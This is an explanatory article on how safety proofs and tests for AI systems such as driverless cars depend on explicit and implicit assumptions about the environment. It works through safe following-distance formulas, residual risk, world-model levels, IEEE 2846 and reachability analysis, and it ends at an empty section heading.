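# Explicit and implicit environment assumptions in the safety verification of AI systems

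## What a safety guarantee says about the environment

Safety verification means showing that a system will not cause a specified kind of harm. When an AI system drives a car, flies an aircraft or moves a robot arm, its safety depends partly on its environment, which means everything outside the system that affects whether it is safe, such as other drivers, weather, road works and the people who use it. Tests in the real environment are slow and sometimes dangerous, and they cover only a small part of what can happen. Engineers therefore rely heavily on descriptions of the environment. The two main methods are to write down conditions that the environment is supposed to meet and prove safety from them, or to fit a model to recorded data and test the system in situations drawn from that model. In both cases, an inaccurate description can make the result unreliable.

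### The car ahead

The claim that a driverless car will never hit the car in front of it is also a claim about the car in front. Its truth depends on how hard that car can brake and whether it might reverse, and until somebody specifies both, the claim is neither true nor false.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out what has to be settled in the simplest case, a single lane on which no car drives backwards. The front car may brake suddenly, at a rate of at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

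$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. Then comes its braking distance, from the higher speed it has reached by that point. The front car's own braking distance counts in the rear car's favour, hence the minus sign.

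The proof is by induction over time. A collision can happen only after the gap has shrunk below $d_{\min}$. As soon as the gap does, the rear car starts the prescribed response. By definition, $d_{\min}$ is large enough for that response to end without contact, either in a full stop or with a safe gap restored. The same argument then applies again from that point.

The gap a driverless car needs to keep depends on how hard the car in front can brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the driverless car has a response time of one second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s². If the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 56.5 metres is enough. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 61.5 metres, and the same driverless car may hit it after keeping a gap of 56.5 metres.

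The worst-case assumption is that the car ahead can brake at an infinite rate. The last term then vanishes and the gap grows to 81.5 metres, since the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow under this assumption, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. They also give up the broader claim that a driverless car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it.

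Even the narrow claim has more conditions than the formula shows. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the same approach, adds a "no comet" restriction to the car-following case, although the approach has no explicit principle for this restriction. Legal texts have such conditions too. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane-keeping system must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, provided that vehicle did not cut in too close beforehand. The rule covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which already narrows the environment considerably. Because a following car cannot determine exactly how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, an engineer who wants to prove compliance must still assume a value for that vehicle's maximum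 braking.

### System, environment, specification

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically, has a standard way to write such claims. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the basic form as $M \models P$, "the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$". $M$ might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and $P$ the property that they never block one another for good. For a system that interacts with its surroundings, verifiers often add a description $E$ of the environment:

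$$E, M \models P$$

In Wing's driving example, $M$ is the car, $P$ is safety, and $E$ includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. Writing $E$ down makes the assumptions about the environment explicit.

The property $P$, also called the specification, states precisely what the system must or must not do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe verification as a procedure that takes a system model, an environment model and a specification, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. They note that a car's specification can be simple, such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving", which can be stated without describing the neural networks inside the car. Modeling the environment is much harder, and they write that in rush-hour city traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables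 the model would need.

A safety claim covers a set of scenarios, each a complete course of events that the system may meet. A counterexample to the car-following claim would be one such scenario, such as the front car slowing gently for two seconds, speeding up, then braking at 10 m/s² on a wet road.

### Residual risk and three kinds of claim

Some scenarios are common and others hardly ever happen, which a yes-or-no specification ignores. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, bring frequency in through the residual risk:

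$$\text{residual risk} = E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not. $P(x;\phi,\pi)$ is the probability distribution of scenarios, and $E$ now means expected value. Since $f$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails. The distribution depends on how both the system ($\phi$) and the environment ($\pi$) behave. For instance, other drivers will probably cut in more often in front of a car that leaves long gaps than in front of one that follows closely. Residual risk therefore depends on the environment as well as the system, so the same car can have a different risk in another city.

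With this definition it is possible to keep apart three claims that everyday language runs together under the word "safe".

One is that the system is safe in every scenario, so that $f(x) = 0$ for all $x$. He and colleagues call this provable deterministic safety. A weaker claim is that the residual risk is provably below some threshold $\theta$, which allows failures as long as their total probability is small enough; they call it provable probabilistic safety. The remaining claim is an estimate. A tester draws $n$ scenarios, usually in a simulator, and reports the share that ended in failure:

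$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim P(x;\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$$

The hats mark the simulator's versions of the system and the environment, which differ from the real ones to some unknown degree.

The car that keeps a gap of 56.5 metres shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose that cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² in one scenario out of a million, and that every other assumption of the proof holds. The claim "safe in every scenario" is then false if any of those hard stops ends in a crash. The claim "the risk is below one in 100,000" is true, because the risk would be only one in a million even if every hard stop ended in a crash. A tester who runs 10,000 scenarios in a perfect simulator has a 99 per cent chance of never meeting a hard stop, in which case the estimated risk would be zero.

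He and colleagues think that the bounded-risk claim is the right goal for complex systems. They cite thresholds of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft, $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ "per population" for driverless cars, a rate that half of survey respondents found acceptable. These numbers cannot be compared directly because their units differ, and a threshold without a unit (per hour, per trip, per scenario) is meaningless.

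Regulators also require less than safety in every scenario. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules also require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. This second requirement concerns the terms with hats in the formula, because a low failure rate in a simulator is weak evidence of safety on the road unless the simulator resembles the road.

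### From a model to the world

A proof is always about a mathematical object, and something has to connect that object to the real system and its environment. He and colleagues write both of their provable claims as statements about the real system in its real environment. They are too generous when they credit a proof of safety in all scenarios with solid guarantees "in all practical applications".

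Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the connection as a rule. They distinguish an abstract guarantee $\hat G$, which is a property of a model $m$ and of the data and other materials $x$ that went into the design or the verification, from an operational guarantee $G$, which is a property of the real system $w$ in its real environment $e$. (Their $x$ is a body of material and has nothing to do with the scenario $x$ above.) An assumption $A$ is a condition on all four together, and it must be possible both for the condition to hold and for it to fail. Then

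$$(m, x \models \hat G)\ \wedge\ (A \text{ holds for } w, e, m, x)\ \Rightarrow\ (w, e \models G)$$

In words: if the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold, the real system satisfies it.

For the car-following claim, $m$ is the set of equations of motion behind the formula for $d_{\min}$, and $x$ might include the brake tests that supplied the value of $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. $w$ is the real car, and $e$ is the real road it drives on. The assumptions are that the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse, that the car behind reacts within a second and can brake as hard as its data sheet specifies, and that its sensors measure the gap correctly. The theorem cannot establish these assumptions, so someone has to check them separately.

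When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer establishes that the system is safe, but the system is not necessarily unsafe. Suppose the front car violates the assumption by braking at 10 m/s², but the rear car happens to react in half a second instead of a full one. The rear car then needs a gap of about 45 metres and has 56.5, so the cars do not collide. The theorem is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to expect this outcome. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a slightly false assumption makes the system only slightly less safe, unless a further proof shows how quickly the guarantee degrades.

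The rule also applies to results derived from data. Li and colleagues give the example of assuming "no distribution shift", meaning that what the system observes in operation follows the same distribution as the model's training and calibration data. Wing had earlier proposed including the data in the claim itself, as $D, M \models P$, and raised the question of how anyone can trust a specification of data that nobody has seen yet. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and that researchers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

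Two collisions show how a false assumption about other vehicles can lead to a crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how a driverless car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The car had seen both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software kept inferring that the front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. In December 2023, a driverless car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes this collision to a wrong prediction of how the towed truck would move. Prediction software made these false assumptions, but a safety proof that relied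 on them would also have guaranteed nothing in either situation.

### Too many scenarios, too few failures

Two difficulties, which He and colleagues call the curse of dimensionality and the curse of rarity, make it hard for engineers to list the unusual cases and deal with each one.

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two speeds, a gap and a braking rate describe the car-following scene. With ten possible values for each, there are $10^4$ cases, which a computer can check quickly. But a scenario unfolds over time. If the front car's braking rate can change every second for ten seconds, that alone gives $10^{10}$ cases, and a second car doing the same in the next lane raises the total to $10^{20}$.

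A proof can sometimes avoid checking each possible behaviour separately. The formula for $d_{\min}$ covers all the braking histories at once, because an immediate stop at the maximum rate is the worst of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also chose their definitions so that a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. But if the rule also required a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the proof would have to consider all the vehicles together.

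The curse of rarity is that dangerous scenarios hardly ever appear in data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a fleet that drove as well as people do would cover about 30 million miles per fatal accident, and almost everything it recorded would be uneventful traffic. Rare events may also cluster. Waymo judged the configuration of the tow truck and pickup "exceptionally rare", but a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes after the first because the truck was still on the road.

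According to He and colleagues, having many variables and having rare failures are each manageable alone. Deep learning has handled problems with very many variables, such as the game of Go, and engineers can calculate the risk of rare failures for structures like offshore platforms, whose surroundings are simple enough to analyse. Driverless cars face both difficulties at once. Nobody may have thought to include the relevant variable, and the data may contain too few examples to reveal the omission. The problem has persisted despite experience. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

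The distinction between explicit and implicit assumptions comes from He and colleagues, who present it as a choice between two ways of handling such an environment. In the first, the verifier bases the proof on an intermediate model of the world, such as the set of all positions a car could reach. This requires explicit assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on how hard cars brake, which others can check one by one. In the second, the verifier samples scenarios from a model learned from data. The assumptions are then implicit, because nobody writes down how hard cars brake and the model reproduces whatever braking was recorded in its data. He and colleagues lean towards sampling, mainly because they expect written assumptions to become too crude or too cautious as environments grow more complex.

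## Telling explicit assumptions from implicit ones

He et al. explain the difference between explicit and implicit assumptions mainly through examples. These examples are enough to tell two research programmes apart, but not to determine what a particular safety claim depends on, because most claims depend on assumptions of both kinds.

An explicit assumption is a stated condition on the environment or the system that a proof uses and that others can check separately. An example is "The car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s²." The formula for the safe gap includes this limit, and anyone with enough recordings of braking cars can look for a counterexample without knowing anything about the driverless car behind.

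An implicit assumption is a condition that a result depends on but that exists only in data or in a model learned from data. Suppose an engineer fits a traffic model to a year of recordings from one city, and a driverless car completes 10,000 scenarios generated by the model without a crash. If no car in the recordings braked harder than 8 m/s², the model will rarely or never produce a harder stop. The result then depends on that limit much as the proof did, but the limit is not written down anywhere. To find it, the engineer would have to generate many scenarios and measure the braking in each. Finding other implicit assumptions would require similar measurements for lane changes, pedestrians, road surfaces and anything else that might matter.

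Telling explicit assumptions from implicit ones is most useful when an assumption turns out to be false. If somebody records a car braking at 10 m/s², the engineer with the proof puts 10 into the formula and gets a new gap of 61.5 metres. The engineer with the traffic model learns only that something is missing from it, and has to collect more data, refit the model and repeat the tests.

### Three similar distinctions

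Implicit assumptions differ from unstated ones, though the two are easy to confuse. A paper on car following might never mention that the front car does not reverse, but the researchers could repair that omission with one sentence. The engineer with the traffic model has no such sentence to add, and could say only that the model assumes motorcyclists behave as they did in the recordings. Li and colleagues also use "implicit" for omissions, as when researchers rely on accurate sensors without saying so, but "unstated" is a better word for those.

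An explicit assumption can be probabilistic. "Cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² in at most one scenario in a million" is as explicit as a fixed limit. People probably confuse explicit with certain because researchers who write down their assumptions tend to write fixed limits. Li and colleagues listed the elements of logic and mathematics needed to formalise the assumptions in their survey, and only 14.1 per cent of those elements had to do with probability, distributions or statistics. Implicit assumptions need not involve probabilities either. A neural network that predicts exactly one path for each neighbouring car is deterministic, yet nobody has stated the assumptions about drivers that its predictions depend on.

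The third confusion is between implicit and learned assumptions. An engineer may derive a braking limit from thousands of recorded stops, but once it is written down, it is an explicit assumption. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to do this on a much larger scale. An agent would learn to predict its environment while building a simplified symbolic version of what it had learned, which a verifier could analyse. This is more a research programme than a finished method, although it builds on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced. If it succeeds, a model could be entirely learned and still have assumptions that people can read.

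### Hard cases

Some models are partly written by hand and partly fitted to data. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes a vehicle and its surroundings with a discrete-time Markov chain, a list of situations with the probability of moving from each one to any other in the next step. A program calculates the highest probability of failure and identifies the most critical situations, so that engineers can improve the vehicle or keep it out of them. The paper leaves automatic estimation of the probabilities for future work, but an engineer could estimate them by counting. If the car ahead began to brake hard 20 times in a million recorded seconds of steady driving, the engineer would give that transition a probability of 0.00002 per second.

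That number is an explicit assumption, since anyone can check it by counting again in other recordings. So is the Markov condition, that the next situation depends only on the present one. It can be tested too, for example by checking whether hard stops cluster. A chain with no situation for "there is a badly towed truck on this road" would make a second encounter with the truck no likelier than the first, but two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. If all the recordings come from dry days, however, then 0.00002 is a figure for dry roads, and nobody could tell this from the chain. The chain's assumptions are therefore mostly explicit, but some implicit ones remain in the fitted numbers.

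Every rule in a hand-programmed simulator is written down, but there may be far too many rules for anyone to list the conditions under which the simulator is right. Listing these conditions is hard even for very small models. In *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005) used a model of a smooth ball falling through a fluid, which takes about a page to describe. They gave nine students and faculty members two weeks to list the conditions that must hold for the model to be valid, and offered a small prize. Together the participants found 29. The winner found 21 of them and the next two found 19 and 16. The researchers did not claim that the full list was complete.

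Some of the 29 conditions are far-fetched, such as the one that rules out effects of general relativity, but others matter in ordinary use. The model is wrong for a golf ball, because dimples change the speed at which the flow of air around the ball becomes turbulent. It is also wrong for long-range artillery, because the air is thinner higher up. Gunners in the First World War discovered this when shells fired at a steeper angle than the one thought best flew further.

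If a falling ball has at least 29 conditions, a simulator of city traffic probably has thousands. These assumptions are unstated, but a patient reader of the code could make any one of them explicit. Until someone reads it, a tester is in much the same position as with a learned simulator, except that reading the code would help, while reading the millions of numbers in a neural network would reveal very little.

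A learned simulator may come with an explicit assumption that its test scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in operation. Like Li and colleagues' "no distribution shift", this assumption can be true or false, and statistical tests can detect some violations. If it were exactly true, every implicit assumption in the simulator would be harmless, including the one about hard braking. But stating it does not identify those implicit assumptions. Testers may confirm that speeds and gaps in the simulator match those on the road and still miss a difference in how often cars brake at 10 m/s².

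Testers who sample from a learned model make explicit assumptions, but mainly about the sampling. These assumptions, such as that the scenarios are independent, can greatly affect how strong the evidence is. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the system passes 10,000 independent scenarios. A system with that failure rate would have had a chance of $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about one in 22,000, of passing them all. Now suppose the tester made the scenarios by varying 100 recorded drives a hundred times each, and that all variations of a drive nearly always end the same way. The test is then little stronger than one with 100 independent scenarios, which a system with that failure rate would have a chance of $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent, of passing.

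Some statistical methods also need assumptions about the world. Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. He et al. describe using it to estimate the chance of a crash from the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, where a negative value means a collision. The method requires the most extreme values to follow a particular family of distributions as the number of observations grows, and they concede that this may fail in most practical cases.

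Their own framework also begins with a judgement about the world, because verifiers have to separate features of the environment that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that do, such as a person trying to defeat the safety measures. Verifiers may use data to model the first kind but should assume a reasonable worst case for the second. He and colleagues count the behaviour of surrounding drivers as nearly independent of the system. This explicit assumption is questionable if drivers treat a driverless car differently from other cars.

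### Explicit assumptions that depend on implicit ones

A driverless car's model of the road combines explicit and implicit assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that any system that acts in the world needs a model to predict what will happen next. For a simple controller, the designers supply this model as equations. A driverless car has to build its model as it drives, using data from its cameras and other sensors. The network that classifies objects in the camera images has, in their words, "only an implicit model", which it has only because all its training images showed roads. The explicit model, which includes the road layout and the positions of other road users, is built by higher-level programs that people deliberately wrote to treat the classified objects as things on and around a road.

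A safety proof for car-following assumes that the car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead correctly. This assumption is explicit because it is written into the proof, and engineers can test it. Whether it holds on a given day depends on what the car's neural network learned about how vehicles look, which is implicit because nobody has stated it. An articulated bus or a pickup facing the wrong way can cause the network to misjudge the gap, making the explicit assumption false without anyone having doubted it.

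Implicit assumptions are also hard to change deliberately. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from outside driving. Developers who fear that a system will discriminate by race can delete race from its training data, but the system may still infer it from postal codes. An engineer can directly change an explicit assumption, such as the 8 in the formula for the safe gap.

### The ladder of world models

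With cases as mixed as these, a scale is more useful than two boxes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer one as part of a general proposal for making AI systems safe. They want every system to come with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They arrange the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

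0. There is no explicit world model.
1. The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
2. Machine learning produces a generator of causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already have, such as those in the scientific literature.
3. The world model consists of causal models that human experts have audited completely, even if machine learning helped to produce them.
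4. Somebody has formally verified that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
5. The proof needs no world model, because it covers all possible worlds.

The higher the level, the further people can check the assumptions. Who or what made the model matters much less, and machine learning may contribute even at level 3. At level 1, all the assumptions about the environment are implicit. At level 2, people can check some of them by comparison with models they trust, and at level 3, experts have examined them all. Level 5 allows no assumptions about the environment, which is rarely possible when the environment can cause the harm. Treating the car ahead as if it could stop instantly removes the assumption about its brakes but requires an 81.5-metre gap, and the proof still depends on the car not reversing. Level 5 is more realistic for claims such as "this program always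 finishes within a fixed time", which can be true whatever the program's input.

By the proposal's definition, a guarantee is always relative to a world model, so level 0 cannot provide one unless the proof covers every possible world. Level 1 is disputed. A verifier could produce a flawless proof about how a system behaves in a black-box simulator, but in an online discussion of the proposal, a sceptic asked why a world model that was trained in the usual way and that nobody can interpret should provide any safety guarantee. A defender replied that it would be easy to see whether such a model predicts harm in a given situation, but admitted that one might not trust it very much without a guarantee from learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learned model performs on new cases. The defender also noted that a world model needs to be accurate only about what matters for the specification.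 This makes the higher levels easier to reach for narrow claims, such as that a system never tampers with a particular sensor.

### Unstated assumptions in published proofs

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers that use written models to prove guarantees about physical systems, looking for what each guarantee assumed. They searched for phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", restated each assumption so that it could be true or false, and tried to write it in formal notation. They discarded empty assumptions such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". This produced 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, assigning 637 labels in total because an assumption could have more than one.

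| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling (how the researchers simplified the system, whether the model is accurate, properties of neural networks) | 53.8% |
| External constraints | 19.0% |
| of which environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| Physical limits, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but perception appeared less often among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. References to neural networks were rarer still, at 1.7 per cent of the formal elements that the assumptions required. When researchers stated a property of a network, it was usually one from training, such as a limit on how quickly the network's output can change with its input. Most assumed only that the network was some smooth function.

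These shares call for some caution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling label could have included assumptions that belonged elsewhere. For example, an assumption about traffic may have been counted as modelling because it was built into a larger mathematical model. Li and colleagues also chose papers with clear guarantees rather than drawing a random sample. Researchers may have checked their sensors carefully but lacked the space to report it.

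Methods that count as explicit still leave much unstated. The missing assumptions about sensing are easier to supply. One paper in the survey proves safety provided that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check against a sensor's records. A paper on car following could likewise assume that the measured gap is never more than half a metre too long, and add half a metre to the safe gap. For neural networks, it is less clear how to state the missing assumption. A limit on how quickly the output changes is explicit and sometimes provable, but it does not establish that the network will recognise a pickup being towed backwards. That depends on the training images being sufficiently like what the car will meet, an assumption that is left implicit in a method regarded as explicit.

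### Checking assumptions that lie in data

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the assumptions about a learned system are in its architecture and training data, and the assumptions about where it may operate are in the test data. They conclude that engineers must examine data to verify these assumptions.

Developers often start from a general-purpose network and train it further for a particular task, such as predicting the paths of other road users. This further training changes the network's weights and therefore its behaviour, so a proof about the original network no longer applies. The finished system needs new evidence that accounts for both the data used for the task and the data it will process in operation.

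Ullrich and colleagues' main example of a suitable method is out-of-distribution detection, in which a monitor compares what the system observes in operation with its training data and raises an alarm when the two differ. Engineers can then restrict the system to conditions where the assumptions hold, or change it so that it needs different ones. This method does check implicit assumptions, but only coarsely. An alarm shows that a situation is unfamiliar but not which assumption is false, and many unfamiliar situations are harmless. A monitor can also miss a dangerous change that looks ordinary, such as unusually strong brakes on a familiar model of car. Ullrich and colleagues call their definition of data-driven assurance broad and leave refining it to future research.

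Bloomfield and Rushby describe a tradition in safety engineering that would not accept such evidence as strong assurance, because tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a learned component may face. They agree that nobody can currently write down the assumptions a large network depends on, but they would rather make safety independent of those assumptions. Their simplest proposal is a separate emergency brake with a basic sensor, such as radar, and control rules derived from the vehicle's physics. Engineers can justify strong confidence in this brake for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

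Within the emergency brake's task, the explicit assumptions are few enough to check. The brake offers no protection outside that task, and it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a gentler safety system that would act earlier, so the emergency brake intervenes less often. This intermediate system would use machine learning, which brings implicit assumptions back into the design, although the emergency brake would still not depend on them.

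## Proving safety from a written model of the environment

An emergency brake for forward collisions is easier to prove safe than a complete driverless car, because engineers can write down everything the proof has to assume. The proof works on a mathematical object that stands between the real system and the safety claim, which He and colleagues call an intermediate model. It can be the set of places a car might reach, a function that measures how close a system is to danger, or a list of situations with a probability for each move between them. For any of these models, someone has to choose numbers that describe the environment, and more cautious numbers usually make the system less useful.

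### What a braking limit costs

Suppose two cars travel in the same lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h). When the leader brakes, the follower keeps its speed for a reaction time of 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. It covers 30 metres before it brakes and $30^2/(2\times 6) = 75$ metres while braking, so 105 metres in all. A leader that brakes at a rate $b$ covers $30^2/2b = 450/b$ metres. The safe gap is the difference:

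$$d = 105 - \frac{450}{b}$$

For any $b$ of at least 6 m/s², we only need to compare where the two cars stop. The leader starts braking earlier and brakes at least as hard, so the follower is never the slower car and the gap is smallest once both have stopped. Like the more general formula for the safe gap, this formula covers a leader that brakes gently, or on and off.

The gap determines how many cars the lane can carry. At 30 m/s, a stretch of traffic 108,000 metres long passes a fixed point every hour. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap $d$, the flow is $108{,}000/(d+5)$ cars per hour.

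| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Leader's braking distance | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 30 m | about 3,090 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | 48.75 m | about 2,010 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 60 m | about 1,660 |
| no limit (the leader may stop dead) | 0 m | 105 m | about 980 |

A stronger assumption, meaning one that rules out more behaviour, lets more cars use the lane but protects the follower in fewer situations. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by about 350 cars per hour, and dropping it altogether reduces capacity by another 680. With no limit, the follower is also safe behind a leader that stops without using its brakes, for instance by running into a stationary lorry.

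The table shows the following distance each assumption requires, but not how much safety that distance adds, which depends on how often leaders brake that hard and what happens when they do. If the follower keeps 48.75 metres and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower is 11.25 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the stationary leader at about 42 km/h. Assumptions about the follower matter just as much. If it can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 6, it needs another 15 metres, which is more than the 11.25 metres it needs when the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

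### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

The calculation is a simplified case of the formula by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which also accounts for the follower accelerating while it reacts. The formula is part of their larger approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

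For each traffic situation, engineers turn the relevant rules into a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, such as a minimum gap, and a response for when the condition is about to fail, such as braking. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains, they must then show that the response prevents a collision as long as other road users follow the rules, and that the car itself follows the rules while responding, so that others can rely on it. For two cars in one lane, the paper proves the first claim mathematically but argues for the second only informally, because it states the rules in words.

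The written assumptions also determine who is to blame for a crash. If the follower responded as prescribed, somebody else must have broken an assumption, and manufacturers have an interest in showing this.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove the rule for cars in one lane. It also translates the proved model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can compare simulated cars with the model and trace any counterexample back to it.

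The choice of values is a matter of judgement. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* quotes one set with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, braking at 4 m/s² for the follower and braking at up to 8 m/s² for the leader. At 30 m/s, these values require a gap of about 70 metres. The table gives only 48.75 metres for the same leader, despite a much longer reaction time, because the follower there brakes hard instead of comfortably.

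IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers, has a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. A presentation by IEEE (2022) shows how it works. For each of a set of common traffic situations, the standard lists which quantities a safety model has to bound. Behind another vehicle, the entry is

$$\beta_{\text{lon}}(t) \le \beta_{\text{lon}}^{\max}$$

which means that the leader's braking never exceeds some maximum. For a car driving alongside others, the list includes their sideways speed, their sideways acceleration and their response time. The bounds are meant to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

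The entries are symbols, and someone still has to choose their values. A review of 30 technical documents that accompanies the standard shows how much the values can vary. Pedestrians at crossings walked at average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but the highest figure for someone running across a junction was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. The presentation found only two cases in which regulators had chosen values themselves. One is a German rule that allows a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 60 metres in the two-car example.

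The 2022 edition is still in force, and IEEE lists one amendment to it, 2846a-2025, which adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. IEEE 3321-2024 is a guide to choosing the values. IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard, so a manufacturer can adopt every assumption on the list and still have a car that misjudges a gap. The group also warns that complying with the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

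### Reachable sets

The two-car proof was short because the worst behaviour of the leader was obvious. On a road with several lanes, bends and junctions it often is not, and verifiers then calculate everything that could happen within the stated limits. The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state that a vehicle could be in after $k$ time steps. If the vehicle moves from state $x$ to state $f(x,u)$ when it applies the input $u$, then

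$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x,u) : x \in R_k,\ u \in U \,\}$$

The verifier must supply the set of possible starting states $R_0$, the equation of motion $f$ and the set of possible inputs $U$. For another road user, $U$ contains the assumption about the environment.

If the leader can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², its rear bumper will be between 26 and 31 metres ahead of its current position after 1 second, between 44 and 64 metres after 2 seconds, and between 54 and 99 metres after 3 seconds. The follower starts 48.75 metres behind the leader's rear bumper and brakes after its reaction time. Measured from the same point, its front bumper is at −18.75, 8.25 and 29.25 metres at those times. It stays behind every position the leader's rear bumper could occupy until it stops after 6 seconds at 56.25 metres, exactly where a leader braking at the limit would have stopped.

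Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, state the general condition that the space the automated vehicle may occupy must never overlap the space other traffic may occupy at the same time. If this condition holds, the vehicle is safe throughout the period examined in every scenario the assumptions allow.

Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so verifiers use larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. Overestimating where other road users could go is safe because it can only cause false alarms. The program in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model of the traffic, then refines the model while computing time remains.

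The sets also grow over time, which is a harder problem. In the example, the leader's range of possible positions is 5 metres wide after 1 second, 20 after 2 seconds and 45 after 3. Over a long enough period, other cars could be almost anywhere, and no plan would pass verification.

### Verifying each manoeuvre while driving

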